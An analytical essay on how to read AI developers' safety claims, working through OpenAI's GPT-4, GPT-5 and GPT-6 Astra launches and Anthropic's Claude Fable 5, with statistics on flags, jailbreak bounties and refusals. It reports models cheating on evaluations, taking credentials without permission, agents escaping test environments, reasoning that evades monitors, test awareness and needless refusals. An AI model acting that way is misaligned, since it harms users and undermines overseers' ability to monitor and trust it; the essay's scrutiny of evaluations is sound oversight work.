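# Process claims and outcome claims in AI safety announcements

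## What a safety announcement says, and how to sort its claims

AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, usually make public statements about safety when they release a new model. Some statements describe the work done, such as the hours of testing or the number of experts who took part. Others report a measurement, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answered in a test. Others are judgements, for example that the model is safe enough to release or that it falls below some level of danger.

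These claims convey different information, and an outsider cannot check them all in the same way. A developer could truthfully report 5,000 hours of testing on a model that failed most of the tests, or an excellent score on a test that took one afternoon. So a reader has to work out what kind of claim each sentence makes before asking what evidence supports it.

### The documents that come with a launch

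The launch post is the short public announcement on the developer's website. The developer writes it for customers as much as for anyone else, and most of it usually describes what the model can do. The developer can also change the post after publishing it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI altered several benchmark figures in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after posting it on September 3, 2026.

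The system card, also written by the developer, is a longer report on the model's tests and safeguards. It grew out of the "model card", which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers proposed in 2019 as a record of a page or two, similar to a warning label on food. As The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) points out, the proposers warned that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". Cards have since become very long. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. They also found that developers often test different things, or run the same benchmark under different settings, which makes it hard to compare results between companies. Cards also change after launch. In a dated change log, OpenAI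 (2026) recorded that it had corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

The card records how the developer applied its safety framework to one model. The framework is the developer's published set of rules for which tests and safeguards a model needs before release, and it covers many models over several years. The developer both writes these rules and decides whether it has met them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, when OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, it treated them as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in the ability to improve AI systems, and chose the safeguards accordingly.

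Only the outside tester's report comes from someone other than the developer, and the developer plays a part in that too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR marks each evaluation as either "Partnership" or "No company involvement" in a list that accompanies *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it. METR stated that it changed no conclusions as a result. It added that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

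### Process, outcome and conclusion claims

A process claim is a statement about what the developer did, such as "We spent six months testing the model." Process claims include how many experts the developer involved, how many hours it spent testing, which frameworks it followed and which safeguards it installed.

An outcome claim is a statement about what somebody measured: "In our test, the model answered two in every hundred harmful requests."

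A conclusion claim is a statement that the model is safe enough or below a danger level, such as "The model is safe to release." Test results alone can't establish this, because someone has to decide how safe the model must be and then argue that the results meet that standard.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a safety conclusion can depend on the argument connecting it to the measurements. METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, if the cheating attempts were excluded. It considered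 none of these estimates robust. METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to reach a judgement, but anyone who wants to check it has to examine those scores and that trend.

### GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI (2023) made both types of claim when it introduced GPT-4. It began with a process claim: "We spent 6 months making GPT‑4 safer and more aligned." It then claimed two outcomes from its internal evaluations, that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for content that OpenAI forbids, and 40% more likely to give a factual response. OpenAI also mentioned early feedback from over 50 experts.

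OpenAI described the six months a little differently in each document. In a longer research post, OpenAI said it spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model with lessons from adversarial testing. The *GPT-4 System Card* says OpenAI spent the six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", partly because it worried that the launch might speed up a race between developers. These accounts are compatible, but readers can't tell from the length of time alone how many people worked on safety, what they tried, or whether it helped.

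The percentages look firmer, and the 82% is the better documented of the two. The system card presents it with a chart of how often GPT-4 and two older models behaved incorrectly on "a challenging set of prompts", but neither the caption nor the surrounding text gives the number of prompts. The figure is also relative. A fall from 50% to 9% is an 82% reduction, and so is a fall from 5% to 0.9%, but a user would immediately notice the difference between those two models. A sentence later, OpenAI more usefully gives the rates themselves. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of 100,000 text snippets, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 6.48% of the time. Readers can calculate the relative drop, about 89%, from these rates, but they couldn't calculate the rates from the relative drop alone.

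The 40% figure is shakier because its meaning changes between documents. On the launch page, it referred to the likelihood of a factual response. In the research post, GPT-4 "scores 40% higher" on an internal test of factual accuracy made up of questions meant to trip a model up. That score doesn't measure how likely an ordinary answer is to be true. The system card uses percentage points instead. It reports that GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding inventions when it had to work from a given text. A 19-point gain is a 40% improvement if the old score was about 48, but 27% if it was 70.

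In the research post, OpenAI stated that "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards, still existed, and in the card it called its mitigations limited and brittle in some cases. The two sentences at the top of the launch page do not include those caveats, but none of this suggests that OpenAI was hiding GPT-4's weaknesses.

### GPT-5 in 2025

OpenAI's August 2025 launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5*, included more numbers. It reported that deceptive responses fell from 4.8% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, to 2.1% for GPT-5 on conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing pictures 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. On prompts designed to draw out flattery, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Each of these outcome claims includes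 a rate for the earlier model, which the 82% claim did not.

For biological risk, by contrast, the post described the testing but not what it found. OpenAI wrote that it had "rigorously tested" the model, "completing 5,000 hours of red-teaming" with partners such as CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British government bodies that test AI models. Red-teaming means having people or programs try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. OpenAI has used outsiders for it since 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The post gave no count or rate of successful attacks and no comparison with an earlier model.

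Sources also differ on the hours of testing. The launch post gives 5,000, which people often repeat as "more than 5,000". CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), published within days of the launch, quoted the system card as giving "more than 9,000 hours of work from over 400 external testers and experts". A year later, The AI Downside attributed more than 5,000 hours to the same card and the same 400 experts. Most likely, the 5,000 hours cover the biological work, as in the launch post, and the 9,000 cover every campaign, as the start of the card's sentence indicates. OpenAI may also have revised the card. The hours are hard to assign to a single launch, because OpenAI described the British institute's red-teaming of its biological safeguards as an ongoing collaboration that covered ChatGPT Agent as well as GPT-5. Outsiders can't determine the correct figure, and knowing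 it would tell them little about biological risk.

### Five questions for an outcome claim

The usefulness of an outcome claim depends on the details given with it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist includes the number of test items, the scoring method, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the uncertainty of the result and human performance for comparison. Five shorter questions are enough for a reader of launch posts, and are applied here to three of OpenAI's claims.

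| Question | GPT-4: 82% less likely to answer disallowed requests | GPT-4: toxic text 0.73% of the time | GPT-5: deception in 2.1% of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the tester count? | Responses to requests for content that OpenAI forbids | Toxic continuations of a text snippet | Reasoning responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive |
| On which test? | An internal set of challenging prompts | RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset | Conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic |
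| Out of how many? | No number beside the chart | A dataset of 100,000 snippets; no number for those used | "A large set" |
| Against what baseline? | GPT-3.5, with its rate only as a bar in a chart | GPT-3.5, at 6.48% | o3, at 4.8% |
| Who did the measuring? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

A result can depend more on what the tester counts than on anything else. METR's figures of 11 hours and 270 hours came from the same model on the same tasks, and differed only because of how METR treated cheating.

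How much of a result could be due to chance depends on the number of cases. Rates of 2 deceptive answers in 100 and 2,000 in 100,000 are both 2%, but the count in the smaller test could easily have been 1 or 4.

The choice of baseline can make a model look better even when every figure is accurate. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers to 5,214 real user prompts, the judges preferred GPT-4 to one version of GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of prompts and to another version on 61.1%. A launch post could have truthfully cited either figure. The test measured helpfulness rather than safety, but it is still a good example of reporting because GPT-4's system card gives the number of prompts and the question put to the judges, and explains that the judges did not know which model had written which answer.

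Readers also need to know which version of the model was tested. OpenAI studied two versions of GPT-4 for its system card, an early one with minimal safeguards and the one it launched, and they behaved very differently. A low rate of harmful answers measured with every safeguard on applies to the product as sold. If somebody finds a way past the safeguards, the rate without them becomes the relevant one.

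Good answers to all five questions make a result interpretable, but the result can still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues likewise caution that their own standard applies only to reporting, and that a clearly reported test can still be a poor one.

### Four levels of checkability

The remaining matter is what an outsider can do with a claim once its meaning is clear. There are four possibilities, from strongest to weakest:

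1. An outsider can test the claim on the product.
2. A named third party confirms it.
3. The published report supports it.
4. The reader must take it on trust.

Claims about how a released model behaves can reach the top level, since anyone with access can send it requests and count the answers. In the days after GPT-5's release, the security company SPLX ran over 1,000 attack scenarios against it. CyberScoop reported that the default version scored 13.6% on SPLX's safety assessment, although scores rose significantly with better prompting. Microsoft had just announced that its own testers ranked GPT-5 among the safest models OpenAI had made. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the testers used different attacks and scoring. To check a developer's claim, an outsider has to measure the same thing the developer did. Outsiders could confirm that GPT-4 refused more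 often than the older model, but they could not reproduce the 82% figure without OpenAI's prompts.

A claim has third-party confirmation only if the third party has confirmed that specific claim. UK AISI's name beside the 5,000 hours shows that the institute took part, not that it vouches for the total, let alone the safeguards. The terms of access also matter. METR was open about its agreement with OpenAI, which would have let the company block publication of parts of the evaluation. The evaluation is still real evidence from a separate organisation.

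At the third level, the reader still depends on the developer's word, but the developer provides much more detail. If a system card describes the test, the grading and the comparison, critics can object to the method and catch inconsistencies, such as the shifting meaning of GPT-4's 40%. A card that only repeats the launch post's sentence gives them nothing more to check.

Most process claims end up at the bottom. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it had put the model through its "full suite" of safety evaluations before release and had collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Both statements may well be true, but the records that would prove them are inside the company, and readers who don't know what the suite contains can't tell what "full" means. Placing a claim at this level doesn't imply that the company is being dishonest. If a testing institute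 published its own hours and findings, that part of the process claim would move up because a named third party would support it.

Process claims can still be useful evidence. For rare and catastrophic harms, there may be no outcome to measure before release, since nobody can count the attacks that a model would make possible. A long and competent search for weaknesses is then some of the best evidence available, provided that the developer reports what it found. Researchers have studied how well effort predicts results, both in hospitals and in corporate environmental reporting.

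### Why mixed sentences need splitting

Developers seldom keep the three types of claim separate. A typical announcement might say, "We tested extensively and found the model safe." This sentence contains a process claim and a conclusion claim, but omits the outcome claim that should connect them, which is what the tests showed. The word "found" makes the conclusion sound like a measurement. Readers who believe the testing happened, as it probably did, may therefore also accept the disputed claim that the model is safe.

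In a milder case, OpenAI wrote in its research post on GPT-4 that it had spent six months aligning the model, "resulting in our best-ever results (though far from perfect)" on factual accuracy, steerability and staying within guardrails. This statement combines a process claim, an outcome claim and a claim that the process caused the outcome. The post gives figures for the outcome further down the page, but none for the causal claim. GPT-4 was also a more capable model than GPT-3.5, which could account for some of the improvement in factual accuracy.

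The biological passage in the GPT-5 post is harder to sort. OpenAI "decided to treat" the model as High capability, which is a process claim because it reports a decision. The company said openly that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold and was acting as a precaution. It also listed its safeguards, including classifiers that run on all traffic and training that teaches the model to withhold dangerous detail. These are process claims too, although outsiders can partly test the safeguards' effects on the product. The 5,000 hours are another process claim, which readers have to take on trust. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", which is the only statement in the passage that bears directly on whether the release was wise. To assess it, a reader would need to know how often attackers got through and what rate OpenAI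 regarded as sufficient, and the launch post contains neither.

A short announcement arguably has no room for such things, and OpenAI refers its readers to the system card, which is a reason to check the card before placing any claim at the bottom level. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) applies much the same test to eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It rates documentation as stronger when an outside reader can trace how the measured ability, the threshold and the safeguards led to the release decision, and as weaker when the reader gets a polished conclusion without the rule behind it. A longer report is not necessarily stronger, since its length can make that reasoning hard to find.

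## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: safer than the previous model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, to replace GPT-5.6 Sol as its leading model. Besides the launch post and the system card, it published a shorter page, the *Safety overview* (2026), listing the seven points it considered most important to know about the launch's safety.

The word "significant" or "significantly" appears ten times in the seven points, at least once in each, but only the third point includes a measurement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the user or developer did not intend. None of the seven points includes the claim that Astra is safe enough to release. That conclusion appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which records that the company's leadership judged the safeguards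 "sufficient" with the help of an internal report that the public cannot read in full.

| Point in the overview | Type of claim | How far an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, so OpenAI strengthened its protections | Unfavourable conclusion; process | The card supports the conclusion; readers take the internal protections on trust |
| 2. Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks | Outcome without a figure; process | Outsiders can attack the product, but not with OpenAI's private prompts |
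| 3. Astra is "better aligned" than Sol | Outcome with one figure; process | The card gives the counts and the method; the tasks are private |
| 4. OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools for misalignment | Process | Customers can see some interventions |
| 5. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor | Unfavourable outcome without a figure | Outside testers confirm part of it |
| 6. Astra behaves more responsibly in browsing and office work | Outcome without a figure | An outside company tested one part; the card supports the rest |
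| 7. Astra is "significantly safer" in higher-risk scenarios | Outcome without a figure | Outsiders can test the product; the card supports it |

### The protections

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attacks on such targets when given a general goal. Irregular, an outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts reported successful attacks on a browser and an operating system, and the company chose the stricter classification. OpenAI deserves credit for that choice, although security teams can also read "Critical" as a sign that this is the most capable model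 OpenAI has sold them.

OpenAI's claims about its protections are process claims. It listed stricter isolation, encryption of the model's files, monitoring of all internal work and alignment tests that can block internal use. Gonzales (2026) adds in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders can't inspect any of this. They would learn the most from the blocking tests, because a test that can block a model needs a pass mark, but OpenAI's account of the tests doesn't include one.

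The fourth point is easier to check. OpenAI now runs an automated monitor whenever Astra uses tools for customers, and the monitor can pause or end a conversation. Customers will notice when it does, and businesses can ask for alerts. The overview mentions the "significant compute cost", which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) put at 20%. This figure measures effort, not how often the monitor catches a harmful action. The card gives more useful information about the monitor's limits. The monitor does not cover one of OpenAI's developer interfaces and cannot automatically pause some requests made through another, and harmful actions can happen before it intervenes.

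### Half as many flags

As with the 82% claim for GPT-4, how much of an improvement "half" represents depends on the starting rate. If Sol had received serious flags on 2% of 54,000 tasks, halving the rate would have reduced the flagged tasks from 1,080 to 540, and a company that switched to Astra would still have about one serious problem in every hundred tasks. At a starting rate of 0.02%, flagged tasks would have fallen from about 11 to 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

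According to the card, OpenAI counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol on 54,218 tasks, or 0.063% and 0.135%, a reduction of 53%. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to luck. If we treat the flags as independent events, the counts are consistent with a true reduction of about 30% to 70%, so "roughly half" is a fair description.

To get these counts, OpenAI took old tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had both models write a new one, while another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor then judged each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and graded the turn from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system.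 In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Grade 4 is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model received that grade.

Astra received a minor flag, meaning a grade of 1 or 2, on 13.62% of tasks, compared with 19.46% for Sol. These flags cover behavior such as overstating confidence or claiming success too early. The 30% reduction is smaller than the one in the overview. It's reasonable to lead with the serious cases, but customers will encounter the minor ones much more often. In one category, searching for credentials, Astra received more flags than Sol.

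The card describes most of the method's limits. OpenAI tested only the final turn, so the simulation would miss problems that build up over a long session of Astra's own actions. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, and the company cautions that the results reflect internal use more than customer use. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a grading model saw a real and a simulated version and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% if it had been guessing.

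Evaluation awareness is a bigger worry. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, Astra may have recognised some of the remaining tests without showing it in its reasoning.

The claim that Astra is "better aligned" also covers more than this simulation tested. OpenAI supports it with several other tests, and Astra did not misbehave at all in some of them. On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card's copy of the seven points now includes a sentence about the limits of these tests, including evaluation awareness. That sentence does not appear in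 the overview as originally published.

### The numbers behind "significantly"

The second, sixth and seventh points contain no figures, but the card has many. OpenAI ran every test in this selection except the two with another organisation's name.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused high-risk biology requests disguised by jailbreaks | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Refused cybersecurity requests disguised by jailbreaks | 59.0% | 91.5% |
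| Refused biology requests that it should refuse (SecureBio) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Fell for a planted instruction at least once in 15 attempts (Gray Swan) | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks, without extra instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the default instructions about asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Answered severe-risk biology requests safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
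| Needlessly refused harmless biology requests | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The score rose from 5.8% for Sol to 97.3% for Astra, but the test put Sol at a disadvantage. OpenAI had instructed the attacker programs to write prompts that would get past GPT models, and it notes that the older models' low scores are "expected" for this reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra's score does not simply reflect training on prompts from the same attackers. Still, a fair comparison would also need attacks designed to beat Astra. Another test in the card comes closer to this, because its attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. Astra improved on that test too.

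The overview also cites "rigorous internal and external" testing for jailbreaks, but the effort involved is hard to compare between launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. For Astra, the more dangerous model, OpenAI reported an estimated 200,000 hours, less than a third as many. This does not necessarily mean that it tested Astra less thoroughly. According to OpenAI, the newer figure covers only part of the work, and its attacker programs now achieve more with the same computing. Both explanations are plausible. The results are more informative than the hours. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks, which it then took steps to block, while four outside red-teaming organisations found none that met its criteria for severity.

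The sixth point has the best outside support. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran 1,810 prompt injection attacks from its own collection on Astra. These attacks hide malicious instructions in material such as web pages. Astra followed the hidden instructions much less often than Sol did, but an attacker with 15 attempts would still succeed about one time in twelve.

When neither model had extra instructions, Astra caused 82% fewer unintended outcomes in office tasks, such as unauthorised payments or leaked data, than Sol did. By default, however, users get a version with instructions about when to ask permission. These instructions helped Sol far more than Astra, so the reduction for customers is about 63%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so neither figure estimates what happens in an ordinary office.

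"Significantly safer", in the seventh point, is stronger than some of the card's own wording. The card summarizes Astra's performance on challenging prompts as "on par with or better than" Sol's. The overview also claims a "Pareto improvement", which means that Astra handled harmful requests more safely without refusing more harmless ones, but the card acknowledges that Astra did refuse more harmless requests in biology. In the relative terms of the third point, Astra is twice as likely as Sol to refuse a harmless biology question, which in absolute terms is about one extra refusal in ninety. Astra also scored slightly lower than Sol for safety in ordinary cybersecurity chats, at 0.970 against 0.983 on a scale where 1 is fully safe. These setbacks are small compared with the gains, but "significantly safer" doesn't reflect them.

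All of these figures compare Astra with Sol, and almost none include a rival. Yet OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Only one of the six rows in the post's alignment table includes another company's models. In that row, which reports OpenAI's internal test of safety in computer use, Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, 18.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 22.0% for Sol. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had measured Astra against Sol and not against its rivals' current models. That objection is slightly too harsh, given this row, and OpenAI took care to run all the models with the same generic tools. But an internal test against three models from one competitor is weak evidence for a claim about all the world's models.

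### Publishing a result against its own interest

The fifth point differs from the others. OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did, and that Astra can sometimes avoid detection when testers push it to. This matters because reading the chain of thought is one of the main ways developers catch a model misbehaving.

The card also reports a test in which OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. A low score is better, because a model that can't control how it writes its reasoning will struggle to disguise it. Among passages of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. Outsiders have confirmed a related change, that Astra can solve much harder problems without writing down any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the limit at problems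 of probably 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the roughly 30 minutes that the UK AI Security Institute had measured for mathematics.

The fifth point is easy to believe because a company has little reason to invent a result that makes its product look worse. It also shows that OpenAI doesn't remove every unfavourable finding before publication. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* similarly credited the company for describing Sol's misbehaviour in its own card. When METR tested Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. METR went further than Transformer and treated the fact that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour as a good sign about the company's safety practices.

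OpenAI deserves only limited credit for disclosing that Astra's reasoning had become less revealing. Outside testers had access to Astra and could measure the change themselves, so hiding it would have been risky. OpenAI also stated the result more mildly in the launch post than in the card. The post said the finding came from tests that "explicitly asked it to evade monitoring", so someone who read only the post would think the problem arises only when Astra is asked to evade monitoring. According to the card, Astra's reasoning was also less revealing in tests where nobody asked it to hide anything, mostly because it wrote less of it.

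Candour about one test doesn't make another test accurate, and here the unfavourable result weakens the favourable one. The monitor that counted 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol judged their chains of thought, and Astra's chain of thought gives a monitor less evidence. Some of the reduction could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

METR anticipated this problem in June, more than two months before the launch. Because Sol's misbehaviour was so overt, METR thought that OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies too. But it warned that it might become more concerned if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Astra did show much less, and a review of the card on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, likewise argues that some of its apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. Another post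 there, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, bases its criticism on the models' reasoning about being tested. For one test, OpenAI did not report how often Sol behaved correctly after such reasoning. The post argues that readers can approximate this rate because Sol reasoned this way nearly every time.

According to OpenAI, a monitor can catch many highly destructive actions from the actions alone, and Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's. Deleting a customer's data, for example, would be hard to disguise. This makes it less likely that hidden misbehaviour explains the whole drop in serious flags, but it is less reassuring about subtler problems, such as a model deliberately doing poor work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra and also saw far less misbehaviour than with Sol on one task. But Astra mentioned so often that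 it might be in a test that Apollo did not consider its low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence "about the model's alignment or misalignment".

OpenAI wrote that it was confident in releasing Astra despite the decline in monitoring, because its tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. But the decline also makes some of those tests less reliable, which weakens the argument.

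### The predecessor as baseline

OpenAI has good reasons to compare Astra with Sol. Customers were already using Sol, so they needed to know whether switching would make things worse. The comparison is also more reliable than either rate alone. In the earlier card, OpenAI explained that it compares one simulation with another so that flaws in the simulation affect both sides. When it checked simulated rates of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT against real ones, they typically differed by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size in the coding simulation would put Astra's true rate of serious flags between about 0.04% and 0.09%, but if the same error affected Sol's rate, Astra's would still be half of Sol's. Comparing Astra with rivals on the same tasks would be hard, since OpenAI would presumably have to send its employees' confidential work to a competitor's model.

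However, Sol was an easy model to beat. OpenAI reported in Sol's card that it took serious misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and added that "absolute rates remain low". The card doesn't give the size of the increase. If Sol's rate was double GPT-5.5's, Astra has only returned it to GPT-5.5's level. Sol also had the worst score of the five models in the launch post's computer-use comparison. When a developer compares each model only with the previous one, it can release a less safe model and then truthfully announce that the next one is safer.

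"GPT-5.6 Sol" is also not a single fixed model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* shows that the company kept the July version in Codex while it released a newer one in August. Sol's reported results also vary. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. The launch post says that Sol went after the target 48% of the time, the card's main text says 55.4%, and an appendix with a slightly updated test says that Sol tried in 59.6% of cases. Astra's figure is zero in all three, so it does better than Sol in each, but the size of the improvement depends on the document.

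More importantly, a comparison with Sol can't show whether Astra is safe enough. At a rate of 0.063%, a company that ran 100,000 similar tasks a day would have about 63 serious incidents daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the incidents are, how quickly someone notices them and what the company would lose. It also depends on how much work people hand over. If Astra's improvements led customers to give it twice as many tasks, there would be about as many incidents as before. OpenAI calls the prevalence "very low", which is a judgement about the absolute level, but the card sets no maximum rate that would have stopped the launch.

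OpenAI wrote in the card that it will not accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit is.

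## Anthropic's Claude Fable 5: no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software and made Fable 5 available to everyone. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that spot risky requests and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. In April, Anthropic had limited a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a few security teams until it had safeguards strong enough for a public release. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended mainly on whether the safeguards now worked.

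According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company had put Fable 5 through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and external adversarial testing. All three are process claims. In its launch post, Anthropic also reported the results of some of the testing.

| Statement in the launch post | Type of claim | How far an outsider can check it |
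|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has made the model "safe for general use" | Conclusion | The card gives much of the argument |
| Over 95% of sessions never fall back to Opus 4.8 | Outcome | Users see their own fallbacks; only Anthropic can count them all |
| The classifiers stop Fable 5 making any progress on hacking tests | Outcome, with no attempt at evasion | The card supports it |
| A bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Process and a null outcome | The card supports it, with large qualifications |
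| UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak | Unfavourable outcome | A named third party confirms it |
| An outside partner got no harmful answers to single cyber requests | Outcome without a number of requests | Readers take it on trust, since the partner has no name |
| Misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8" | Outcome and judgement | The card supports "similar" better than "low" |
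| Anthropic will keep business customers' data for 30 days to catch attacks | Process | Readers take it on trust |

Anthropic explained what it meant by safe enough. It thought that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. The *System Card* (2026) for the two models adds that Anthropic expected the safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Readers can compare that expectation with what the testers achieved. To judge whether several days is enough, they would also need to know how quickly Anthropic notices a new attack, which the launch post doesn't give.

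### What 1,000 empty hours can show

The best-known claim in Anthropic's post is that its bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, and a universal jailbreak is one method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly all requests of a given kind. The claim is more useful than the 5,000 hours OpenAI reported for GPT-5 without a result. Still, it takes some arithmetic to judge how reassuring a result of zero should be.

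Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*). Finding none can't prove that *r* is zero, but it does put an upper limit on *r*. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate at which testers would have a 5% chance of finding none. Setting e^(−*rT*) = 0.05 gives *rT* ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/*T*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 hours, the limit is about 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours.

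| True rate per 1,000 hours | Chance of finding none in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

The bounty usefully rules out safeguards weak enough for testers like these to typically find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours, because they would almost certainly have found several. But finding none is little help in judging whether the safeguards would last 1,000 hours or 10,000, because that result would be unremarkable in either case.

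One find every 333 hours would be poor protection, because ten people working full-time put in 400 hours a week. If a product has 100 million users and one in a million of them spends ten hours attacking it, they spend 1,000 hours in total, about as many as the whole bounty. Anthropic would need 30,000 hours without a find to lower the limit to one every 10,000 hours. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it, so the time to the first find matters much more than the average rate.

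The limit of 3 per 1,000 hours is an upper bound. The true rate could be far lower, and the calculation gives no reason to think it is close to the limit.

### Whose hours, and on which model

The calculation applies to Fable 5 only if the testers attacked Fable 5, and most of them didn't. According to Anthropic's card, participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, protected by a similar set of safeguards. By June 5 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed represented "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". That estimate works out to about 36 seconds per attempt.

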